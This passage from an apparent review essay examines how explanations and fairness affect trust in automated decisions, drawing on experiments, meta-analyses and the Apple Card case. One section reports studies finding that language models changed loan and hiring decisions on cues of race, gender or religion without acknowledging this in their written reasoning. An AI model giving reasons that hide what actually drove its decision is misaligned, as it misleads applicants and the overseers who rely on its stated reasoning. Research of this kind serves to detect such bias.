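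| Confidence in final answer (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rating of the justification (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Likely to ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

Explanations increased agreement and confidence in both cases. The increase in agreement was larger for correct answers, by 11 points against 4.6, but Kim and colleagues did not find a significant difference between the two. Participants rated the justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for correct ones, and explanations more than halved the share who would have asked a follow-up question. (Wrong answers did better than correct ones even without explanations because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

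Part of the effect may be that people trust an answer less when it comes without a reason. After the experiment, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it came without an explanation. One of them wrote, "One sentence answers felt incomplete".

The wording made some difference. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to a question about Brazil, then gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

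Links to sources worked better. When answers had no explanation, adding links raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When wrong answers came with both links and an explanation, agreement went back up to 76.9%.

Explanations can increase agreement with errors and still make people more accurate overall. If the model is right a share p of the time, the figures in the table imply that explanations change people's accuracy by

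11.0p − 4.6(1 − p) percentage points,

which is positive whenever p is above about 0.3. In this experiment p was 0.5, and accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7%. The harm falls on the cases in which the model is wrong, and a person who reads a single explanation has no way of knowing whether hers is one of them.

Some researchers object to treating agreement with a wrong answer as overreliance. Jessica, writing on a Columbia University statistics blog in 2023, gave the example of a person who correctly judges that an AI is more likely to be right than she is and follows its advice, which happens to be wrong. Most people who study reliance would count this as a mistake, although her decision was sensible. The objection applies to the 78.2% of wrong answers that participants accepted without an explanation, since they could not know which answers were wrong. It applies less to the rise to 82.8%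 with explanations, because explanations that helped people recognise errors would have lowered that figure.

### More trust, but few better decisions

If explanations taught people when to rely on a system, people should make better decisions with them. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which people chose between two options, one of them correct. People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than those who received only the advice, by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outperform a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. The average correlation between explanations and trust implies a larger effect, of about 0.4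 standard deviations, for which the figure would be 61%.

Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. It was 0.05 in the studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The effects of feature importance, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly.

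Haag also found a much larger gain of 0.52 standard deviations when comparing people who had both AI advice and explanations with people who had no AI help. Most of this gain comes from the advice, so a firm that quoted the figure as the benefit of explaining its system would overstate that benefit.

The contrast with the results on trust suggests that much of the trust that explanations produce is poorly calibrated. More trust is useful if people have been ignoring good advice, but then their decisions should have improved by more than this. The comparison is loose, because the two meta-analyses cover different studies and Haag's is limited to tasks with a right answer. An applicant reading a refusal letter has no such task, but she may still want to judge whether the lender made a mistake. The findings on wrong answers give little reason to think that a plausible explanation would help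 her.

### Clinicians and other cases without a clear rise

Explanations don't consistently raise professionals' trust in an AI system. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) found ten studies of practising clinicians published up to March 2023. Explanations raised trust in five studies, had no effect in three, and either raised or lowered it in two, depending on the explanation. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

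Counting the five positive results overstates the support for explanations, because the evidence varies in quality. In the largest study, Liu and colleagues surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who saw an AI's results as more explainable were more inclined to trust it, but this is again a correlation. In another, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, though people are not always good at saying what changed their minds. One study had ten physicians, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part.

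In the largest of the three studies without an effect, Gaube and colleagues showed X-rays to 223 physicians, with and without marks that pointed out what mattered in the image. The marks improved the diagnoses of physicians who were not radiologists, but neither they nor the radiologists became more confident in their conclusions. Explanations usually do the reverse, making people more confident without helping them.

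The two mixed studies, both by Naiseh and colleagues, suggest some conditions under which explanations fail. Physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that were long, redundant or irrelevant to the case, and sometimes used them only to confirm what they already thought. In the larger study, the 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot incorrect recommendations. Rosenbacke concluded that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations tend to raise trust, while complex or contradictory ones can lower it. Truss and colleagues found that the added text raised trust more among participants who had used explanation tools less often.

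Who provides an explanation may matter more than its content. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which Cech and Wagner worked with residents on a tool that showed them their carbon footprints. Residents valued details of how the tool calculated the figures, but these details had little effect on their experience of it or their intention to use it. They trusted it mostly because researchers had built it rather than a profit-seeking company. A lender that explains its refusals lacks that advantage. Almost all the experiments on explanations used fictional or academic systems whose makers had nothing to gain from the participants.

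### How long the effect lasts

There is little evidence on how long the extra trust lasts. The studies by Truss, Gao, Kim and their colleagues each measured effects within one sitting, which typically took 15 minutes in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Gao and colleagues noted that the designers of the trust questionnaire they used recommend giving it several times over a longer period.

Even studies in which people could learn from experience rarely track the change. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) covers 74 studies of people working with AI, only 10 of which included conditions where participants found out how their decisions had turned out. Three of those 10 tracked how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial, which doesn't show what happens to trust over months. The other seven reported only averages. None of the 10 compared people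 who received this feedback with people who did not.

The effect may well fade for people who use a system every day, since they learn how often it is right and need its explanations less. A reader who had written a thesis on decision support in acute care commented on Jessica's post that clinicians tended to abandon such tools after a month or two because the tools added nothing. This is only an anecdote, but researchers can't detect that kind of decline in a single session.

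Loan applicants, by contrast, may read one refusal letter in several years and never learn whether the decision was a mistake, so experience would do little to correct the impression the letter made. They may also forget the letter long before they next choose a lender. A firm that explains its decisions to win customers needs the extra trust to last until then, and none of these experiments followed people long enough to find out whether it does.

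## How fairness and unfairness affect trust

An applicant can't see how a lender treats different groups, so she judges the lender mainly by how it treated her and whether she got the loan. People trust a system less when researchers show them that it favours one group, but showing them that a system is fair doesn't seem to raise their trust much.

### What one applicant can see

The lender from the earlier example approves 60% of men and 45% of women. To detect that gap, someone would need a sample of decisions large enough to rule out chance. By a common standard, a test should have an 80% chance of finding the gap if it exists (80% power) and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if it does not. The number of decisions needed from each group is then

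n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The rest of the formula divides the random variation in individual decisions by the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as wide would take about four times as many decisions.

An applicant sees only one decision. Under the same approximation, she would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the gap even if she asked ten men and ten women how their applications had gone.

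Her own result does carry a little information. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the lender approves women 60% of the time, as it does men, or 45% of the time. A woman's chance of refusal is 40% at the fair lender and 55% at the unfair one, so a refusal should raise her estimate that the lender is unfair from 50% to

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.40) ≈ 58%.

An approval should lower it to 43%. Either way, she has learned very little about how the lender treats women.

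### What people judge by instead

According to fairness heuristic theory, people would like to judge an outcome by comparing it with what others received. If they don't know what others received, they use the fairness of the procedure as a substitute. In *How do I judge my outcome when I do not know*, van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997) used this idea to explain the fair process effect, in which people think better of an outcome when the procedure seems fair. A follow-up by van den Bos, Wilke and colleagues (1998), *Evaluating Outcomes by Means of the Fair Process Effect*, calls the idea substitutability.

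A refusal letter is one of the few parts of a lender's procedure that an applicant sees. If the theory is right, a letter with reasons should make the decision seem fairer, even though it contains nothing about other applicants. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested the effect of reasons on 4,250 people in Germany, who read about decisions on refugee transfers, daycare places and university admissions. The decisions came with no reasons, a bare statement that they followed the applicable regulations, the general criteria, or reasons specific to the case. Case-specific reasons made decisions seem fairer than no reasons or more abstract ones did, and the effect was larger for automated decisions than for human ones.

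When people judge a procedure, they care more about what it means for themselves than for others, according to In-Mind's *Fairness Judgments*, which cites a 1998 experiment by Lind, Kray and Thompson.

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured both influences in one experiment. They recruited people who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and told them that an algorithm would decide whether they earned a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. Each person saw a table of the algorithm's error rates. In the biased version, the error rate was 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and 0.7% for white workers and 14.1% for those in the "other" racial category. In the unbiased version, every group's rate was between 6.2% and 6.5%. Participants had to answer a quiz about the description correctly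 before continuing. They then learned whether they had passed, which the researchers had decided at random.

Among the 579 people in the analysis, failing lowered perceived fairness by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25), and seeing the table that described severe bias lowered it by 0.40 (0.18 to 0.62). A person's own result therefore had about two and a half times the effect of the table, although it gave them no further information about how the algorithm treated groups.

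Self-interest may not be the only reason that failing lowered perceived fairness. Most of the 579 (426) had expected to pass, and a failing grade looks like a mistake by the algorithm to someone who is confident in her work. But failing also lowered perceived fairness among those who had expected to fail (p = 0.02), which is harder to explain as a reaction to an apparent mistake.

Bias lowered perceived fairness by about one point more when an outside company had built the algorithm than when the platform's own staff had. It also lowered perceived fairness by about half a point more when the organisation published details of how the algorithm worked. Publishing these details had no clear effect on perceived fairness overall.

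*For me or against me?* reports six experiments with 2,794 people in total, based on fairness heuristic theory. When a decision went against them, people judged AI to be fairer than a human decision-maker and reacted less negatively, partly because they saw AI as unemotional. Reminding them that AI can be biased weakened this effect. A refused applicant who has never heard about biased algorithms may therefore see the software as impartial when it is not.

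### Announcing that a process is fair

If people can't observe whether a process is fair, a firm could tell them that it is. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, tested this with 329 students in 39 courses at a German university. The students ranked topics for presentations or projects, and each received one. In some courses, the lecturer twice described the allocation process as fair, and the survey afterwards repeated this. In the others, nobody mentioned fairness. The researchers also varied whether students believed that an AI or the lecturer had allocated the topics, although the same non-AI algorithm did so in every course.

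The announcement had no detectable effect on trust or perceived fairness. For both measures, Esch and colleagues reported a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, of 0.19, so the results were about five times more likely if the announcement had no effect than if it had one. With the groups combined, average trust was 4.00 out of 5 with the announcement and 3.91 without it.

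The result is less clear for AI alone. Among students who thought an AI had allocated the topics, trust was 3.98 with the announcement and 3.72 without, a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. This is almost the same size as the non-significant effect of the fair statement in the experiment by Angerschmid and colleagues. Among students who thought the lecturer had decided, trust was slightly lower with the announcement. The test of whether the announcement worked differently for AI was inconclusive, and a small benefit is still possible.

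Students who were happier with their topics trusted the process much more. But they rated their satisfaction after the allocation, so someone in a bad mood could have given low ratings for both satisfaction and trust. The randomly assigned pass and fail results on Mechanical Turk are better evidence that outcomes change people's judgments.

The topic allocation was also a weak test of group fairness. The announcement did not mention men, women or any other group, and students probably had little reason to suspect discrimination. If they already assumed the process was fair, the lecturer told them nothing new.

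### What happens when people see a gap

Trust falls when people see figures that show unequal treatment. Draws, Szlávik and colleagues (2021), in *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users*, asked 489 people to imagine that their bank offered an app, the AI Advisor, that suggested ways to save and invest. Participants first read that users' bank balances grew by an average of 20% a year, compared with 10% for non-users. They rated their trust in the app's recommendations and said whether they would use the app. They then saw the same figures split by gender and answered again.

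Women and men who did not use the advisor both gained 10% in every version. The figures for users varied, always in men's favour or equal:

| Version | Men's annual gain with the advisor | Women's annual gain with the advisor | Changed from willing to unwilling | Changed from unwilling to willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 20% | 20% | 1 of 124 | 2 of 124 |
| Little bias | 25% | 15% | 9 of 121 | 1 of 121 |
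| Strong bias | 30% | 10% | 23 of 121 | 1 of 121 |
| Extreme bias | 35% | 5% | 16 of 122 | 1 of 122 |

Of the people who saw a gap in one of the three biased versions, 13% decided against using the advisor, compared with under 1% of those who saw equal figures. Trust also differed between the versions (p < 0.001), but when Draws and colleagues compared them in pairs, only the extreme version had a significantly larger drop in trust than the equal one. A firm may therefore lose some users over a moderate gap without much measurable loss of trust.

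The difference between versions accounts for about 4% of the variation in how people's trust changed, calculated from the published test. Atf and Lewis's average correlation implies a similar share for explainability, though that figure concerns the level of trust, not changes in it. The comparison is therefore loose, but it gives no reason to think that once people can see fairness, they care much less about it than about explainability.

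Women in the extreme version had a practical reason to lose trust, because female users ended up worse off than women who did not use the advisor. Men recognised that they would benefit as much as before, yet their trust fell too. Draws and colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's loss of trust (p = 0.096), and a Bayesian analysis favoured an equal loss by nearly four to one. This is only moderate evidence of equal losses, but it suggests that people object to unfairness even when it works in their favour. The researchers did not test whether men and women also became equally unwilling to use the advisor.

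A disclosed gap has this effect only if people understand it. *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings* (Utz, 2024) reports two experiments in which people saw the percentages of men and women to whom an algorithm had mistakenly given bank loans they could not repay. A higher percentage for men meant that the algorithm had been too lenient with them. In the first experiment, with 594 people, the figures were 10.8% for men and 6.2% for women. Of those who saw these figures, only 47% could say afterwards that the algorithm favoured men, and 29% thought it favoured women.

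In the second experiment, with 399 people, Utz made the gap larger and easier to see, and 77% got the answer right. Participants rated the biased algorithm as more discriminatory than the unbiased one (5.26 against 4.42 on a seven-point scale), but only slightly less acceptable for making loan decisions (3.37 against 3.59), a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who had understood the figures, the difference in acceptability was larger and significant (3.18 against 3.62). Utz had not planned this comparison, and people who understand such figures may also differ from others in their attitudes. Still, a lender that publishes error rates in this form might not lose much approval, since many readers would not know which group it favoured.

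### Which gaps people find unfair

People may accept a gap in accuracy between groups if they think it has a legitimate cause. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most with some knowledge of machine learning, to rate the fairness of systems that predicted cancer in two racial groups. Participants often saw the accuracy of a separate model for each group, then rated three combined systems. One matched the better model's accuracy for both groups, one had the average of the two models' accuracies for both, and one kept each group's original accuracy.

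Participants preferred systems that were equally accurate for both groups when the separate models had been equally accurate, or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed by ten percentage points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. For example, if the original accuracies were 95% and 85%, participants tended to rate a system that kept them as fairer than one with 90% for both groups, and even as somewhat fairer than one with 95% for both. Raising both to 95% would make nobody worse off, so perhaps participants doubted that it was possible, or treated the original figures as the natural standard.

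Their ratings also depended on how much data each group had contributed. Keeping the gap had no significant advantage when the group with the more accurate model also had more data, which suggests that participants suspected a problem with the data collection. They were more willing to accept the gap when that group had less data, because the difference then seemed to come from the difficulty of the task. These participants were young and technically trained, so other people may not reason this way. If customers do, a lender that published its approval rates of 60% and 45% could limit the damage by giving a convincing reason for the difference, even if that reason was wrong.

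People's reactions also depend on whether an algorithm or a person discriminates. In one of the eight studies in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told 770 participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of its screening gave women lower ratings. Half read that a personnel specialist had given the ratings, and half that an algorithm had. Average outrage was 73 out of 100 at the specialist and 61 at the algorithm, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how prejudiced participants thought the specialist or algorithm was. The difference in outrage was smaller, at 0.26 standard deviations, in a British sample of 1,503 people.

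An average of 61 is still well above the middle of the scale, so people were not indifferent. But in other studies in the series, they were less likely to hold a company responsible, or legally liable, for discrimination by its algorithm than by its employees. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did. If this is right, a firm that hands decisions to software suffers less damage to its reputation when they are unfair, but also benefits less when they are fair.

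Customers show a similar tolerance in their buying intentions. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination*, Duani, Barasch and Morwitz asked more than 350 people to imagine finding out that an insurer set prices by age, gender and social class. Participants judged the prices fairer, and were more likely to buy, if an algorithm set them than if a sales manager did. Barasch attributed this to people seeing an algorithm's decision as "just math, not personal".

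In contrast, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster on four studies with 1,252 people, found that people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so rival research groups with different expectations can't fully explain the disagreement. It may come from how the researchers described the algorithm or the discrimination, but for now a firm can't count on the public forgiving discrimination by its software.

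### The Apple Card

In 2019, Goldman Sachs lost customers' confidence over accusations of discrimination, though a regulator later found no discrimination. Apple had launched a credit card that August with the bank, which decided who received credit and how much. In November, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders replied that he had also received far better terms than his wife.

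INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) recounts that Apple's customer service representatives reportedly told the entrepreneur's wife that they did not know the reason for the difference, but that they were not discriminating and it was "just the algorithm". In effect, they claimed the process was fair without giving any evidence, and the complaints spread.

In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services used regression analysis on nearly 400,000 applications from New York and found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The spouses who complained typically had different credit scores and borrowing histories from their partners. In some couples, for example, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

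The bank could have approved women and men at different rates, or given them different average limits, and still produced this finding. The lender in the running example could also pass such a test if differences in income and time in the job fully explained the gap between its approval rates. The department noted that women in the United States generally still qualify for less credit than white men and pay more for it.

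When the department asked, Goldman Sachs could identify the reasons, such as income, debts and missed payments, for every decision that people had complained about, but it had not told the customers. US lenders must explain refusals, but not the size of a credit limit, and the bank made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal. The department concluded that more openness could have reduced the confusion, and that a quicker review would have given customers "a greater sense of fair treatment". According to Banking Dive, the department said that poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency had undermined trust in fair credit decisions.

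Unlike most applicants, the couples could compare their results with each other's. But one man's limit and one woman's limit are far too few to detect discrimination, as the calculation for the lender's approval rates shows. With no explanation of the process, the couples had little else to judge by. Goldman Sachs treated similar applicants fairly, but this did not protect the bank because nobody outside it could observe that treatment until the regulator had analysed the data. The findings came out 16 months after the first complaints.

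After the complaints, the bank raised both wives' limits to match their husbands' and dropped the six-month wait. The bank and Apple later published an account of how they set credit terms and started a programme to help rejected applicants qualify. Most of these changes explained decisions or made them easier to challenge. That made sense if customers' main problem was not understanding the decisions, but a bank that did discriminate could have responded in much the same way.

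The case can't show how much trust the bank lost, because nobody surveyed customers before and after the complaints, and the people who complained were not typical applicants. Most usually had no trouble getting credit, which is partly why the decisions surprised them.

### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

The experiment by Draws and colleagues most directly tests whether firms lose more trust by being unfair than they gain by being fair. Everyone said whether they would use the advisor before and after seeing figures for men and women, so the change in the group shown equal figures measures what a firm gains by disclosing that it is fair. Only 2 of the 124 people in that group became willing to use the advisor, while 48 of the 364 people in the three groups shown a gap became unwilling. But if most people were willing from the start, few could have become willing, which would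 exaggerate the contrast.

Some people also remain unconvinced by figures that should reassure them. In Utz's second experiment, women rated the unbiased algorithm as more discriminatory than men did (4.65 against 4.20), though both groups saw the same two almost equal error rates. The gap was similar in the first experiment. Women may expect lending algorithms to disadvantage them and distrust evidence to the contrary, or they may doubt that one pair of error rates can show whether an algorithm is fair. That doubt would be reasonable, since a lender can have equal error rates on the loans it grants and still refuse too many creditworthy women.

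People give a firm credit for fairness if they can see that it made a choice. Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Fair to be Accurate?*, described a company that had to choose between two hiring algorithms. One was very accurate at finding good candidates but favoured men over equally skilled women, and the other was less accurate but gave both an equal chance. In their first experiment, with 113 people in Britain, participants felt emotions such as anger and contempt more strongly when the company chose the biased algorithm, by 0.60 standard deviations, and felt more gratitude and admiration when it chose the fair one, by 0.49.

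The two effects are similar in size, which is evidence against a strong asymmetry. The effects on what people expected to say about the company differed more. Through these emotions, the biased choice added 0.72 points to negative word of mouth, and the fair choice added 0.30 points to positive word of mouth. But the estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.33 to 1.09 and 0.04 to 0.57, so the difference could be due to chance. Participants also compared only these two choices, with no company that had made neither, so the experiment can't separate what the fair company gained from what the biased one lost.

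The study also gave fairness an unusual advantage, because participants knew that the company had given up accuracy to treat women equally. Real customers rarely hear about such decisions. Seeing a company make this sacrifice may persuade people where a lecturer's assurance does not, though participants' approval of the fair choice depended on how much accuracy the company gave up.

The most likely explanation for the asymmetry is that most people assume a system is fair until they learn otherwise. Equal figures confirm what they already believed, while a gap is new information. If so, fairness could earn more trust among people who expect discrimination, provided they believed the evidence. Testing this would require measuring how much bias people expect before showing them the figures, which none of these experiments did. For now, the evidence suggests that treating groups equally mostly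 protects a firm from losing trust, and that the firm needs this protection only if someone outside it can find the gap.

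## Whether explanations and simple models make decisions fairer

Experiments give little evidence that explanations help people find and correct unfair decisions, so a firm that pays for explanations can't count on getting fairer decisions too. Explanations help people notice when a model uses gender directly, but not when it uses a proxy for gender, and they also make people more likely to follow the model's biased decisions. A simple model that ignores some facts about applicants can be both less accurate and worse for a disadvantaged group than a more complicated one.

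### Gender and its proxies in loan decisions

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked 350 people in the United States to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a deliberately biased model. The applicants came from the records of Prosper, a lending website, but the researchers gave each one an invented gender so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. The model was trained on these records and learned to predict that women were less likely to repay on time.

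For some participants, the model used gender, which each applicant's profile showed. For the others, the profile showed the applicant's university but not their gender, and the model used the university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

Each participant judged five women and five men. The model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay, a ratio of 0.67, which is below the four-fifths benchmark. Some participants also saw a bar chart of feature importance. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each input, so the bars came from the model's real weights rather than from an approximation of the model.

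When the model used gender, participants with explanations rated it as less fair than participants without them did. When it used the university, explanations made no significant difference to these ratings. But whichever input the model used, explanations lowered the ratio of women's approvals to men's, because participants approved fewer women and about as many men. (Participants still made fairer decisions than the model alone would have.)

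Participants' written comments suggest why. They judged the universities by their own impressions when they had no explanations, but some who saw explanations took the model's low weight for a women's college as evidence that the college was bad. One wrote that "the applicant didn't go to a good college". The woman refused a loan in the earlier example is in a similar position, because a short time in a job looks like a sensible reason for refusal whether or not it is a proxy for gender.

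Explanations also made participants more accurate, but this doesn't justify the lower approval rate for women. The researchers estimated accuracy from records in which they had made women less likely to repay, so refusing more women could raise measured accuracy.

After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths benchmark. Some participants who saw universities also got a chart of which ones had mostly female students. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table shows the significant effects. The approval ratio is women's approval rate divided by men's.

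| What changed | Perceived fairness, model uses gender | Approval ratio, model uses gender | Perceived fairness, model uses university | Approval ratio, model uses university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations added | Lower | Lower | No clear change | Lower |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Bias and universities' gender mix disclosed, no explanations | Not tested | Not tested | Lower | No clear change |
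| Bias disclosed to people with explanations | No clear change | No clear change | Lower | Higher |
| Bias and gender mix disclosed to people with explanations | Not tested | Not tested | Lower | Higher |
| Explanations and disclosure, compared with neither | Lower | No clear change | Lower | No clear change |

Disclosure made decisions fairer only when the model used a proxy and participants also had explanations. Even then, it seems mostly to have undone the harm from the explanations, because participants given both disclosure and explanations made no fairer decisions than those given neither. The groups had about 45 to 70 people each, which could have been too few to detect a modest benefit.

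Between the two rounds, every participant learned of the bias, so no group judged ten more applicants without knowing about it. Practice might explain some of the improvement, but the participants without explanations had the same practice, and their approval ratio did not change significantly.

These participants were amateurs playing the role of loan officers, not applicants. Professional officers might recognise more proxies, but they might also be more confident that the model's reasons are sound. One participant, after reading about the bias, wrote that if the AI was discriminating "it probably has a good reason to".

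Explanations may lead people to make less fair decisions even after they lose access to the model, as happened in an earlier experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite. In another experiment they cite, people who saw that a model used a protected trait overruled it more often, including in cases where this made the decisions less fair, so an officer who notices bias may still not know which decisions to change.

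Older research was more encouraging, but its participants had an easier task. In *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019), 160 online workers rated the fairness of predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. In some cases, changing only the defendant's race would have changed the prediction, and one type of counterfactual explanation showed this explicitly. Participants rated these cases as less fair than others, and the difference was clearest with the counterfactual explanations.

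This worked only for participants who already thought using race was unfair. About a third thought it was fair or had no strong view, and they did not rate a model trained on racially biased data as less fair than one trained on corrected data. Participants could see race among the inputs, so they did not have to recognise a proxy for it. They also rated decisions without having to correct any.

### Charts that show the bias itself

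An explanation could instead describe the model's bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested charts that showed how strongly a model was biased against a racial group and how much each input contributed to that bias. The researchers asked 48 people in the United States to decide whether to grant parole, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They based the cases on real criminal records from Florida, but copied each record across races and sexes so that no group had a worse history.

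Every participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The order of the three conditions varied. The AI was simulated and was right half the time. A random number generator produced the charts, half of which showed high bias and half low.

For each participant, the researchers then calculated the absolute difference between racial groups in accuracy, in the share refused parole and in several error rates. They did the same for men and women. The table gives some of the averages in percentage points. The last row estimates the gap in accuracy that a completely unbiased participant would show by chance; this estimate is not from the study.

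| Gap between groups | Alone, 8 decisions | With AI, 16 decisions | With AI and charts, 32 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy, by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Share refused parole, by race | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Accuracy, expected by chance | 28 | 20 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues concluded that the charts made decisions significantly fairer than those people made alone, without making them less accurate overall. But the number of decisions alone could produce this pattern. Someone who judges only four Black and four white candidates will see her accuracy for one group move by 25 points with a single mistake. If she is right 60% of the time for both groups, as participants were on average, and makes n decisions about each, the expected gap is roughly

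0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n),

which gives the last row of the table when n is 4, 8 and 16. The observed gaps in accuracy are no larger than this in any condition, so there is little sign of a bias for the charts to have reduced. The charts were about race, yet the gap between men and women fell by a similar amount, which is also what chance would produce.

Before the study, the researchers ran a simulation to check for this problem and found that the extra variability from unequal numbers of decisions was not significant. That result is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. A study with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the question.

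Participants' decisions to refuse parole were also more accurate with the charts. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 53% with recommendations alone and 45% when participants worked on their own. The 45% is oddly low for people who were right in 60% of their decisions on evenly balanced cases, and it may partly reflect participants who refused parole to almost nobody. But participants found the tool harder to use with the charts, rating it 65 out of 100, compared with 76 when they worked on their own.

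### What language models leave out of their reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning before giving a decision, which provides an explanation that nobody has to reconstruct afterwards. However, this reasoning may omit what drove the answer, a problem that Turpin and co-workers had described by 2023.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real resumes, changed only the details that signalled race or gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. When told not to discriminate, the models treated the groups almost equally. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates and women.

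Asking for reasons removed the racial gap in one set-up, but the gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They searched the models' reasoning for any mention of race or gender, using keywords and a second language model, and found none. They also examined 63 resumes for which one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and found no acknowledgement of this in its reasoning.

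Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of test and applied it to seven models, partly on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They altered one detail at a time to find ones that changed decisions but that the models rarely gave as a reason. They counted a detail as unmentioned if the models cited it in their reasoning for at most 30% of the applications where it had changed the decision.

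Five of the seven models approved women more often than men with the same finances, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, usually without giving gender as a reason. Three favoured applicants with better English, which could be a proxy for nationality. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often. In one example, it approved one version of an application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

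A lender could turn either version into a plausible letter. The biases here favoured women and minorities, unlike the bias against women in the lender example, but a reader would find either kind equally hard to detect. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that an altered detail may also convey other information, and that not every unmentioned influence is unfair. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

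More open reasoning doesn't guarantee fairness. Grok 4.1 Fast's responses mentioned applicants' race and gender far more often than the other models' responses did. For one racial cue in the study, 67.5% of its responses did so, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan cases, its responses often mentioned an applicant's background and described it as irrelevant, yet the model still approved women more often.

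Both teams had to compare many decisions to find the biases. Karvonen and Marks also reduced the biases by locating the activity inside the models that distinguished Black from white candidates and women from men, and shifting it to a neutral midpoint. This cut the gaps in interview rates to under 2.5 points, and usually under 1, but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Research into how models work can therefore make decisions fairer, but this method requires access to the model's internals and doesn't give applicants an explanation.

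### Why a simpler rule can be worse for everyone

A lender could avoid misleading explanations by using a model simple enough to follow directly. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved that this has a downside under certain assumptions. They considered an institution that ranks applicants and accepts a fixed share of them. They defined efficiency as the average quality of the accepted applicants, and equity as the share of those applicants who come from a disadvantaged group.

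Their main assumptions are about how the groups differ. Two applicants with the same features are equally good whichever group they belong to, but the disadvantaged group has fewer of the features that go with high quality. In symbols, if f(x) is the quality of applicants with features x, and A(x) and D(x) are the numbers of such applicants in the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, then

f(x) > f(x′) implies A(x)/D(x) > A(x′)/D(x′).

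They also assumed that every combination of features occurs in both groups and that different averages never happen to be equal.

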